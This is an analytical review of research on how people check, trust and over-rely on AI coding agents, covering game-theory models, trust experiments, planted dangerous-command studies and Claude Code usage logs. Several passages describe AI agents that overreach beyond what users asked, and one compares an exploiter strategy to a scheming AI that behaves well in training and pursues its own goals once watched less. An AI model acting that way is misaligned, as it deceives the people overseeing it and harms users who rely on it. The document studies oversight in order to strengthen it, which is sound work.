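Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, object that sending money in the classic game is both the trusting move and the cooperative one. The amount sent therefore measures both, so it can't show whether trust leads to cooperation. Recording checks separately solves this. Suppose two developers each hand every website repair to the same coding agent. One tests every repair, while the other tested the first few and now tests one in ten. They use the agent equally, but only the second trusts it, in the sense of checking it less often after seeing its early work.

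The idea is older than AI agents. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that trust spares people the effort of working out everything that could go wrong. Jon Elster described trust as deciding to deal with someone and then deciding not to monitor them.

Perret and colleagues' measure counts only strategies that begin with regular checks and ease off after the agent behaves well, because a low level of checking could have causes other than trust. Someone who has never checked anything may be careless or in a hurry, and her behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's record.

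### What easing off saves and risks

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) had already used evolutionary game theory to model such a strategy with AI in mind. This method studies populations in which each player follows a rule and tends to copy the rules of players who earn more. It shows which rules spread and which die out, without assuming that any player works out the best one.

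In the model, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, and each has to pay to find out what the other did. For instance, a sales chatbot cooperates by recommending products that suit the customer, and the customer cooperates by continuing to use it.

Under tit-for-tat, the best-known rule for such games, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies her partner's last move, so she has to check every round. The trust-based rule starts the same way. Once the partner's good moves outnumber the bad ones by a set margin, the player cooperates and checks only occasionally, with a fixed probability. If a check reveals a betrayal, she returns to tit-for-tat.

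Suppose a game has 20 rounds, the threshold is 3, the later checking probability is 0.1 and each check costs 0.2. With a partner who always cooperates, the average cost per round is

(3 × 0.2 + 17 × 0.1 × 0.2) ÷ 20 = 0.94 ÷ 20 = 0.047

Tit-for-tat pays 0.2 a round. The trust-based player makes 4.7 checks on average instead of 20.

The saving leaves her open to a partner who cooperates for three rounds and then betrays her. Han and colleagues included this strategy among those competing. By their formula, such a partner would betray her in 8.3 of the remaining 17 rounds on average before she stopped cooperating, and in one game out of six she would never find out. Raising the checking probability to 0.25 would cut this number to 4.0, but the cost of checking a good partner would rise from 0.047 to 0.0725 a round.

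Their simulations, with 100 players and games averaging 50 rounds, show the same trade-off. Whenever checking cost anything, the trust-based rule did best at an intermediate checking probability, because players who checked more often wasted money and those who checked less often lost out to exploiters. With a checking probability of 0.25, the rule was the most common as long as a check cost less than about 0.3, where mutual cooperation earned 1. When checks were expensive, players who always betrayed became dominant.

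In games of about 20 rounds with very high stakes, exploiters dominated because even a brief betrayal gained them so much. In longer games, the trust-based players had enough good rounds to make up for such losses.

### Trust without more cooperation

Perret and colleagues extended the analysis to games with less temptation to betray, including the stag hunt, in which a player does best by cooperating if the partner does too. The trust-based rule remained common there, but making it available hardly changed how often players cooperated, because most cooperation came from players who never checked at all. In the prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal is more tempting, making the rule available raised cooperation at every checking cost they tried. This is a good reason to measure trust and cooperation separately, since trust was common in both games but had little effect on cooperation in the stag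 hunt.

Trust also helped when players made mistakes. If one player betrays the other by accident, a tit-for-tat player betrays them in return, and the pair can then spend many rounds retaliating. A player who didn't check doesn't know about the betrayal, so they don't retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust increased cooperation most when 2% to 3% of moves were mistakes.

This benefit probably doesn't carry over to coding agents. They don't retaliate, so a developer who overlooks an agent's mistake has no feud to avoid and ends up with a faulty refund page on the live site.

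### When companies respond to users

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models two groups, users and companies that build AI systems. A company can either pay extra to be safe or be unsafe. Each user follows one of five strategies. The table gives their average payoffs per round, using the paper's settings and a cost of 0.5 per check.

| User's strategy | What she does | With a safe company | With an unsafe company |
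|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | Uses the system and never checks | b = 4 | μb = −0.8 |
| Never adopt | Never uses it | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Uses it once, then checks every round and continues only if the last round was safe | b − ε = 3.5 | μb/r − ε = −0.58 |
| Trust-based | Plays tit-for-tat until she has seen three safe rounds in a row, then keeps using it and checks occasionally | b − mε = 3.76 | μb/r − ε = −0.58 |
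| Distrust-based | Plays tit-for-tat until she has seen three unsafe rounds in a row, then stays away and checks occasionally | b − ε = 3.5 | μb/r − mε = −0.32 |

Here b is the benefit of a safe system, ε the cost of a check and r the number of rounds, which is 10. The factor μ is −0.2, so an unsafe system does net harm. If a user checks in each of the first three rounds and then eases off, checking in a quarter of the other seven, her share of checked rounds over the whole game is m = (3 + 7 × 0.25) ÷ 10 = 0.475.

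A company earns 4 from each round of use. Safety costs it 0.5, and unsafe companies pay a penalty, which is 0.1 in several of the simulations. A safe company earns 3.5 a round from anyone who uses its system. An unsafe company averages 3.9 a round from a user who never checks but only 0.39 from one who does, because she leaves after the first round. If every user at least tries the system, a company earns more by being safe as long as more than about 11% of users check.

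Users have a reason to let that share fall, because once companies are safe, never checking earns 4 and every kind of checking earns less. A user who never checks benefits from other users' checks, so her own record doesn't show whether she is relying too much. Never checking may be sensible for her until too many people do the same. In the simulations, companies became safe when the checking cost was low and alternated between mostly safe and mostly unsafe when it was 0.5. When it was 1, companies became unsafe and users stopped using the systems.

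The mathematical analysis finds three simple long-run outcomes:

- Nobody uses the systems, and companies make them unsafe. This is stable whenever an unsafe system is worse for users than having none.
- Everyone uses unsafe systems. This is stable if the systems are still of some use and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Everyone uses safe systems. This is stable if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety.

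Bashir and colleagues conclude that the safe outcome requires both a sufficient penalty and checks cheap enough for users to keep making them at least occasionally. Their proof supports only the first condition. In its safe outcome, nobody checks, and the penalty alone keeps companies acting safely. The case for cheap checks comes from the simulations, in some of which they kept companies acting safely even though the penalty was far below the cost of safety. So the two conditions look more like partial substitutes than joint requirements. Cheap checks can still matter when penalties are high, because the outcome without users may also be stable, and users' strategies affect which outcome a population reaches.

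### What people do when checks cost money

*Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2014) tested paid checking with 152 students, who played 12 rounds of a trust game in fixed pairs. If the trustor declined to trust, both players got 15 tokens. If she trusted, the trustee could either share, so that she got 30 tokens and he got 25, or keep 50 and leave her 5. One group of trustors always learned what the trustee had done. Another could find out for free, and a third could find out by paying 5 tokens. Trustees never learned whether the trustor had checked.

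Trustors took the risk, the classic measure of trust, in 64%, 69% and 71% of rounds respectively, with no significant difference between the groups. They checked all 233 of their trusting moves when checking was free, but only 47% of 254 when it cost 5 tokens. The price caused this difference, so researchers can interpret a fall in checking as a rise in trust only if the price of a check has stayed the same.

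The price stayed the same within the paying group. Most of its trustors checked in the first round, but after the fifth, trusting without a check was more common. Individual trustors checked less over time only if they had seen the trustee behave well early on, as the trust-based rule predicts. They also had less to gain from late checks, because what they learned could help only in the remaining rounds. But that would have reduced checking regardless of what the early checks showed, so it can't be the whole explanation.

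Trustees expected fewer checks as the game went on, and many of them cheated in the second half. Trustors who had to pay to check received 47% of the pair's earnings in the first six rounds but only 39% in the last six. In the other two groups, trustors received about 45% in the last six rounds. Yet trustors who had to pay expected as much honesty as those who didn't, so at least some of their unchecked trust in the late rounds was over-reliance.

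Politeness can also make people check less. Ma, Sanfey and Ma (2020), in *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions*, let 37 people look at up to 25 of a trustee's past decisions before choosing whether to invest €6. They looked less when each look cost 5 cents. When looking was free, they also looked less if they thought the trustee would hear how often they had looked. The most common belief was that looking a lot would make the trustee less likely to share.

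They also checked fewer times when a trustee's record was clearly good or clearly bad. The data fit a simple rule in which people keep checking until their uncertainty is tolerable. Few checks can therefore mean that a person is sure the partner is dishonest. Similarly, the distrust-based user in the 2026 model no longer checks regularly after a bad run. A fall in checking indicates trust only if the person keeps relying on the partner.

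Both experiments were about trust in people, although a computer generated the trustees in the second. Perret and colleagues suggest an experiment in which an AI adviser recommends products or answers questions about a text, and users can pay to verify its advice. The experimenter would vary how often the adviser is right.

### A checking curve for real users

For someone who uses an agent repeatedly, the models suggest plotting how often she checks against the run of successes she has just seen:

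checking rate after k successes = tasks she checks ÷ tasks she delegates, counting only tasks that follow k known successes in a row

A tit-for-tat user's checking rate stays at 100%, while the trust-based user's rate in the 20-round example drops from 100% to 10% after the third success. Pooled data from many people would probably show a more gradual drop, because people have different thresholds. The run of successes should include only those the user knows about, since she learns little from a correct repair she never looked at.

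After a failure, researchers can plot a second curve and compare how fast the two fall. If a developer's checking rate first took four good repairs to fall by half, but takes ten after a failure, her trust is returning at less than half the original speed. The 2025 model predicts that a player who discovers a betrayal will check every round from then on, whereas the 2026 model predicts that she will check less often again after three more good rounds. Researchers also need to report how many users abandoned the agent after a failure, because those users are missing from the second curve and their absence makes the recovery look faster than it was.

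Researchers also need to know how much someone would check an agent with no record. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this for AI models checking their teammates in a cooperative game, by comparing each model with a version that remembered nothing from earlier games. When the teammate was reliable, four of the six models made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks with memory than without it. After failures, trust took longer to return than it had taken to form. For two of the models, two failures in a row led to more suspicion than two far apart, so a curve for human users should also record the spacing of failures.

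Chen's totals include checks on all teammates, including the one whose reliability the experiment controlled. According to the published averages, GPT-5.1 without memory made 2.8 checks per game, only about 0.2 of them on that teammate. Nearly all of the reduction in checks therefore involved the other teammates, which ran on the model being tested. A version with human players should record which agent and what kind of task each check concerned. Experimenters can't erase people's memories, but they can randomly assign some participants an unfamiliar agent.

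The curve shows how trust develops, but researchers have to compare it with a sensible policy to tell whether that trust is excessive. Suppose a developer starts by treating every possible failure rate for an agent as equally likely. After k good repairs and no bad ones, she should estimate a 1/(k + 2) chance that the next one is bad. If catching a bad repair saves 20 times what a check costs, checking is worthwhile until she has seen 18 good repairs in a row. Checking less often after three good repairs would then be over-reliance, and still checking every repair after 100 would be under-reliance.

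### Other reasons for the same curve

This calculation, like Han and colleagues' models, assumes that a player who pays for a check always learns the truth, but a developer can test a repair and miss the fault. Suppose an agent gets 20% of repairs wrong. With perfect checks, it has a 51% chance (0.8³) of passing the first three checks. If checks catch only half of its errors, the chance rises to 73% (0.9³), so an unreliable agent earns trust more easily. Missed errors also help the exploiter in the 20-round example, who could betray the player in 11.6 rounds instead of 8.3. In both cases, researchers would see checking fall as if nothing were wrong, so they also need to measure how many errors the checks catch.

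A user may also check less because she is tired. Fatigue grows with the number of tasks regardless of how the agent performs, whereas trust should depend on the agent's record. An experimenter could distinguish fatigue from trust by replacing a familiar agent with an unknown one after a long good run. If the user starts checking again, she probably trusted the first agent, and if she doesn't, fatigue or habit is more likely. The experimenter could also give two groups the same number of tasks but agents with different success records.

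Another limitation of the 2026 model is that its companies stay safe or unsafe for the whole game. A user can learn which type she faces with one check in the first round, and her later checks of a safe company never find a fault. All three checking strategies also reduce an unsafe company's payoff by the same amount, since users who follow them leave after one round. The model therefore can't show how often a user should keep checking, and it doesn't cover a system that fails only after working well for a long time.

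The two earlier models do cover this through the exploiter, which Perret and colleagues compare to a scheming AI that behaves well in training and pursues its own goals once people watch it less closely. An agent can also get worse without intending to. Its supplier may replace the underlying model, or the developer may start giving it harder repairs because the easy ones went well. Its good record is then weaker evidence of how well it works now, and a checking rate that was sensible last month may now be too low.

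## Do people catch a bad action when asked to approve it?

Counting how often users check an agent doesn't show how many bad actions they catch. Many coding agents stop before running a command and ask the user to approve it. If a developer clicks "approve" without reading the command, the log records the same approval as if she had studied it for a minute.

When dangerous commands are rare, a developer's approval rate won't show whether she reads them before approving. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who reads them all and refuses only that one approves 99.9%, while one who approves without reading approves 100%. A change in the rate over time is also hard to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people reviewing agents' code approved 27.9% of it at first and 42.4% once they had more experience. The reviewers may have become careless, or the code may have improved.

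Researchers can get around this by planting an error and recording whether the person catches it. Dissanayake and colleagues did this with the silent defects in their Python tasks. Researchers then know the right answer for at least one decision and don't have to wait for a rare real fault.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

Aviation psychologists used this method long before coding agents existed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system missed some, which participants were supposed to notice. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

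After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system caught substantially fewer of its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable the automation was, so the failures were not too hard to see. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of such studies, concludes that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

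Later research also links complacency to rare faults. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems, and one in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even without complacency, people get worse at detecting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them, as *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes. A developer approving commands faces all these conditions at once, because she has her own work to do, nearly every command is harmless, and the session may last all afternoon.

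### One dangerous command per tester

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, would stop asking most users to approve each action. In the new default, "auto mode", an AI classifier decides whether to allow or block each action instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with the largest planted-error experiment on approval prompts so far.

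Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

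Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% for commands that came early in a session to about 5% for those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

With this many testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. It is less clear how far the figure applies to developers at work. Anthropic published the result in the announcement of a product change it was arguing for. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obviously dangerous they were.

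The testers also had no project of their own at risk, and in the model by Huang and colleagues, low stakes are enough to make a capable worker stop checking. But people who know they're being evaluated may take more care than usual. The experiment can't show which effect was larger.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result also doesn't show how catches would be spread across testers. One tester in seven might read every prompt and catch nearly anything, while the rest never read. Or all of them might read occasionally and each catch about one dangerous command in seven. A company could deal with the first situation by choosing reviewers who read the prompts, but not the second.

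The 13.6% figure also doesn't measure what careful people can do. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It called the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully.

Outside commentators have mostly accepted the result. Willison (2026), a software blogger, agrees that constant approval requests wear people down, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), but not of the tester experiment. No independent group appears to have repeated that experiment.

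### The missing false-alarm rate

The announcement reports how often testers refused a dangerous command, but not how often they refused a safe one. Signal detection theory needs both:

- the *hit rate* is the share of dangerous commands that a person refuses
- the *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe commands that she refuses

Under the theory, every command gives her some impression of danger, and she refuses the command if that impression is strong enough. Dangerous commands make a stronger impression on average, but some safe commands look alarming and some dangerous ones look routine. *Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the average impressions made by safe and dangerous commands, in standard deviations. *Bias*, c, is how far her threshold for refusing lies from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means she leans towards approving.

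d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(16%) is about −1 and z(2.5%) is about −2.

Suppose the testers refused 3% of safe commands. This is an assumption, borrowed from the share of permission prompts that Claude Code's users reject in ordinary work. Then

d′ = −1.10 − (−1.88) = 0.78

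c = −½ × (−1.10 − 1.88) = 1.49

On that assumption, the testers were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and strongly inclined to approve. Someone equally able to tell them apart, with no bias toward either answer, would catch 65% of the dangerous commands but also refuse 35% of the safe ones, which would make the agent almost unusable.

Other assumptions lead to quite different conclusions from the same 13.6%.

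| Assumed share of safe commands refused | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.09 |
| 1% | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.10 |

In the last row, testers refuse dangerous commands no more often than safe ones, as if they weren't reading them. In the first row, they can tell the two apart fairly well but almost never refuse. Clearer prompts might help the testers in the last row, while those in the first need a reason to act on their suspicions, or an easier way to do so. The published figures are consistent with either row. The testers must have answered thousands of harmless prompts during the study, so if the vendor kept those answers, Anthropic could find out which row describes the testers without a new experiment.

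A strong bias towards approval can be right. The best threshold depends on how rare dangerous commands are and how much harm each kind of error does. With the assumed 3% and one dangerous command in 1,000, the testers' threshold would be best if approving a dangerous command did about 310 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. If a needless refusal wastes one minute, the harm from approving a dangerous command would equal about five lost hours. A developer whose agent could delete the shop's customer records could lose far more, so for her the same threshold would be over-reliance by the policy standard.

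### Why the catch rate fell

The drop from 17% to 5% may reflect fading attention, or testers may have become more reluctant to refuse any command. If they refused 3% of safe commands throughout, their sensitivity fell from 0.93 to 0.24. If that rate fell from 3% to 0.5%, their sensitivity didn't change, and they only became more reluctant to refuse. Someone who has just seen 50 harmless commands has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

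The testers who saw the planted command late may also have differed from those who saw it early. Testers who click through prompts without reading them get through more prompts in the same time, so the late group would contain more of them unless the experimenters randomized the command's position and made sure everyone reached it. Anthropic doesn't say that the experimenters did both.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* gives a little more evidence, from an informal browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The game's author analysed 409,000 decisions and compared players who completed the same number of commands, which partly corrects for fast clickers. In every group, players missed fewer threats after the first couple of commands and then more towards the end. But these runs averaged only about ten commands,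 and the author suggests players may have rushed as time ran out.

In one study, people who had fewer prompts to answer did not catch more bad actions, which suggests that fatigue is not the main cause. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about all 18 actions refused 59.6% of the overreaching ones. A second group answered only ten prompts, because a model had already let eight harmless actions through, and refused 53.9%.

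A third group wrote standing rules in advance and then answered 10.9 prompts on average. When one of the seven actions reached them as a prompt, they refused it only 33% of the time. This figure is less reliable than the other two because it leaves out actions that their rules had already allowed or blocked, and because Yan assigned some of the group's members without randomisation. Having fewer prompts didn't make anyone visibly more careful, but the session took about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter much.

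### When researchers record both mistakes

Yan also recorded how often people refused actions that the task required, which makes it possible to calculate sensitivity and bias. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) did the same in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests. Half of the requests were unsafe. In a typical unsafe request, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks fine, but the agent built the file from raw invoice data that the user had said not to send.

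One group saw an ordinary approval prompt, and another saw a log of everything the agent had done, along with the user's original instructions. A third saw the same facts as the log, rearranged so that a single statement explained what the action would lead to. A fourth group, not shown here, saw the prompt with the exact details of the action. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages, so they may understate how well individuals can tell good requests from bad.

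| Who decided | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not published | – | – |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Half | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | Half | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
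| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | Half | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

More information seems to have helped people tell unsafe requests from safe ones, but also made them more inclined to refuse both. Someone who looked only at the unsafe requests would have credited the whole improvement to better judgement. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence worked better than showing the plain log, because with 20 people in each group, the difference in unsafe approvals could easily be due to chance.

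People in both studies refused far more bad requests than Anthropic's testers did, even though many of those requests were less obviously bad than a clearly dangerous command. The participants saw bad requests often, so they had reason to be suspicious. Judging requests was also their main task, whereas the testers had coding to do. The 1993 experiments found the same contrast between people who only monitored and people who were busy with something else. Studies with many bad requests therefore probably overstate how often people catch them during ordinary work.

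### Planting more than one error

A better experiment would plant several errors of different difficulty, because the catch rate depends heavily on the error. In the group asked to approve every action, Yan's participants refused 79% of the time when the assistant proposed posting publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% when it proposed phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Some who allowed the call may have been glad of it, even though nobody had asked for it, so a clearly dangerous command would be a less ambiguous test.

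Players of the scalex.dev game missed 12% of obviously destructive commands and 35% of attempts to reach files outside the task, such as stored passwords. They missed 65% of uses of one innocent-looking command, `npm run analyze`, which ran a script that sent data to an outside server, even though the game had displayed the script just above the prompt. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that people miss small but consequential errors in a detailed record of an agent's steps. Experimenters who need harder cases could borrow from the 128 prompts that *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used to test Claude Code's classifier. In those prompts, the user's aim is clear but the scope or risk of the action isn't.

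Choosing the safe commands for a test needs as much care as choosing the dangerous ones. If every safe command is obviously harmless, people can score well by refusing anything that looks technical. The game's players refused 88% of obviously destructive commands, but they also refused 45% of the time when shown `rm -rf dist/`, which looks destructive but only clears out old build files. Their sensitivity is about 1.3 when measured against that command, but would be about 3.2 against a routine command that they refused 2% of the time (an assumed figure).

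When a study plants several errors, catching one puts people on guard for the others. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. These numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Programmers also fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. Planting only one command, as Anthropic did, avoids this problem.

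Experimenters can reduce the effect by not telling people what they missed and by placing the planted commands at random among a fixed number of prompts that everyone completes. Random placement would also help them see why the catch rate falls. If people refuse fewer dangerous commands late in the session than early on, but just as many harmless look-alikes, they have become worse at telling the two apart. If they refuse fewer of both, at least part of the change may be a growing habit of saying yes.

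The planted commands also have to stay rare, or people will be more alert than they are at work. If each tester sees five of them and they make up 2% of all prompts, each tester has to answer 250 prompts, so the experiment would probably have to run over several days.

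## What do usage logs of real agents show?

Experiments with planted errors are hard to run for days at a time, but companies that supply AI agents already record months of real work. Their logs show which actions a user approved or refused, when she interrupted the agent, how long it ran between her messages and which permissions she had set. They rarely show whether an action was right, so if a developer approved 300 commands in a row, researchers usually can't tell from the log whether she should have refused any of them.

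Researchers therefore can't sort logged decisions into over-reliance and appropriate reliance. They can see how behaviour changes as people gain experience, but they have to infer what the change means.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on the API they could see only single tool calls, such as running one command or sending one message. They analysed a random sample of 998,481 of these calls.

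New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

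On the API, a human was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data. When they checked its method by hand, Claude's findings of no human involvement were nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so both percentages are upper limits. The true gap could be wider or narrower than 20 points, depending on which tasks Claude misjudged more often.

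The unit of the sample is also the tool call rather than the job, so an agent that makes 200 calls to finish a job counts 200 times as much as one that makes a single call.

### Do experienced users watch more closely?

Anthropic argues that experienced users supervise agents no less than new users do, but in a different way. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The published averages are consistent with this account, but also with experienced users supervising less. Suppose 40% of experienced users' turns take place in sessions without manual approval. Each row below gives the same overall interruption rate (the numbers are invented).

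| What might be happening | Turns interrupted without manual approval | Turns interrupted with manual approval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who give up approvals watch closely | 21% | 1% | 9% |
| Both groups interrupt equally often | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| People who give up approvals never step in | 0% | 15% | 9% |

The rates in the first row would also produce the new users' 5% interruption rate, with 20% of their turns running without approval. In the last row, the people who stopped approving actions have also stopped supervising the agent, so all interruptions come from other users. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would show which row is closest to the truth.

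Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than to correct them. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing context or corrected something. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Longer turns also leave more time to interrupt. If people interrupt at a steady rate per minute, nearly doubling the length of turns would raise the share of turns interrupted from 5% to 9%. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

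Users who stay may differ from those who leave. The curves cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most to give up approvals from the start. To find out, researchers would have to compare their early sessions with those of everyone else.

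Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the rise in sessions without approval may also come from users discovering that they could change this setting. A user who changes it once adds months of such sessions to the logs, although she made only one decision.

Anthropic says the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". But people can use an AI more without trusting it more. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Many kept using the AI as before after serious errors because they felt it let them do more with their lives. One man, who had received investment advice based on an invented figure, said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." A checking-rate curve, which tracks how often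 someone checks the AI's work after a run of known successes, would be better evidence of trust than a count of sessions.

### The claim that agents get too little freedom

Anthropic also concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. This is a claim that users as a whole under-rely on the agent, and it comes from the company that sells the agent.

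Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, so Anthropic infers that better models can't be the only cause and that existing models could already have worked for longer. But Anthropic acknowledges that more ambitious tasks and product improvements could also have produced a smooth rise. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

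Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude again judged which tasks had succeeded. An improving agent would produce this pattern even if staff had intervened the right amount throughout.

The comparison with capability tests is weaker. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The longest turns in Claude Code last about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that METR's figure measures the time a person would need, while the Claude Code figure measures the time the agent spends working. An agent might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes. Developers also have good reason to monitor an agent that fails half the time.

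The overhang may well exist, but the logs can't establish it. By the policy standard, users rely too little only if the time they would save by intervening less outweighs the harm from the extra errors. Anthropic could test this by making the agent stop less often for a random subset of consenting users, then comparing time spent and the quality of the finished work with those of the other consenting users.

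### Commands, plans and settings

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts by August 2026. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. If both figures count the same thing, the refusal rate more than halved, though the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. Anthropic suspects that many people approve prompts by reflex. Its planted-command experiment supports this better than the approval rate does, because testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

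The 97% also leaves out every action that never produced a prompt. Anthropic's figures for June 2026 suggest that there were many of these:

- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking.
- 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules such as one allowing any Python program, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.
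- 62% had at some point used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

These settings can distort the approval rate. People who would approve almost anything have probably turned off many of their prompts, so the rate may understate how readily users as a whole let actions through. A narrow rule that allows harmless commands without a prompt would also lower the rate, even if nobody became more careful, because it removes easy approvals and leaves the doubtful ones.

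Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more than single commands, which is likely, since a plan is easier to understand and gives more information about the result. But the rejected plans weren't necessarily bad. A developer may reject a sound plan because it reminded her of something she forgot to ask for, and she loses little by doing so because the work hasn't started. She may also mistake a correct plan for a bad one. In one task studied by He and colleagues, people who edited a correct plan tended to make it worse.

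Anthropic has also tried to measure harm. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier decided whether to allow actions instead of the user.

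This is closer to a measure of over-reliance than an approval rate is, because it concerns what went wrong. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have kept manual approval. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and the announcement doesn't give the flagging rate for each mode. If the safety systems flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three auto-mode sessions in 1,000, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall (7.2 sessions per 100,000, compared with 6.3).

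### When automatic approval becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Claude Code's individual and team plans. It remained optional for Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through the API or cloud providers, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. On 22 October, the company said it would extend the default to most Claude apps the following week.

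The same log entry can now mean something different.

| What the log records | When manual approval was the default | With auto mode as the default |
|---|---|---|
| A session without manual approval | The user had changed a setting | The user may have done nothing |
| A session with manual approval | The user may have done nothing | The user or her employer chose it |
| A prompt that the user approves | Usually for a routine command | More likely to concern an action that the classifier blocked |
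| An interruption | Less needed by new users, who approved each step | A main way for new users to stop the agent |

A new user who has never opened the settings now counts as giving the agent a lot of freedom. If Anthropic redrew its February curve for accounts opened since the change, the curve would probably start near the top, but that would not be evidence of a surge in trust. Refusing auto mode is now more informative than accepting it, because it may mean that the user distrusts the classifier or does unusually sensitive work.

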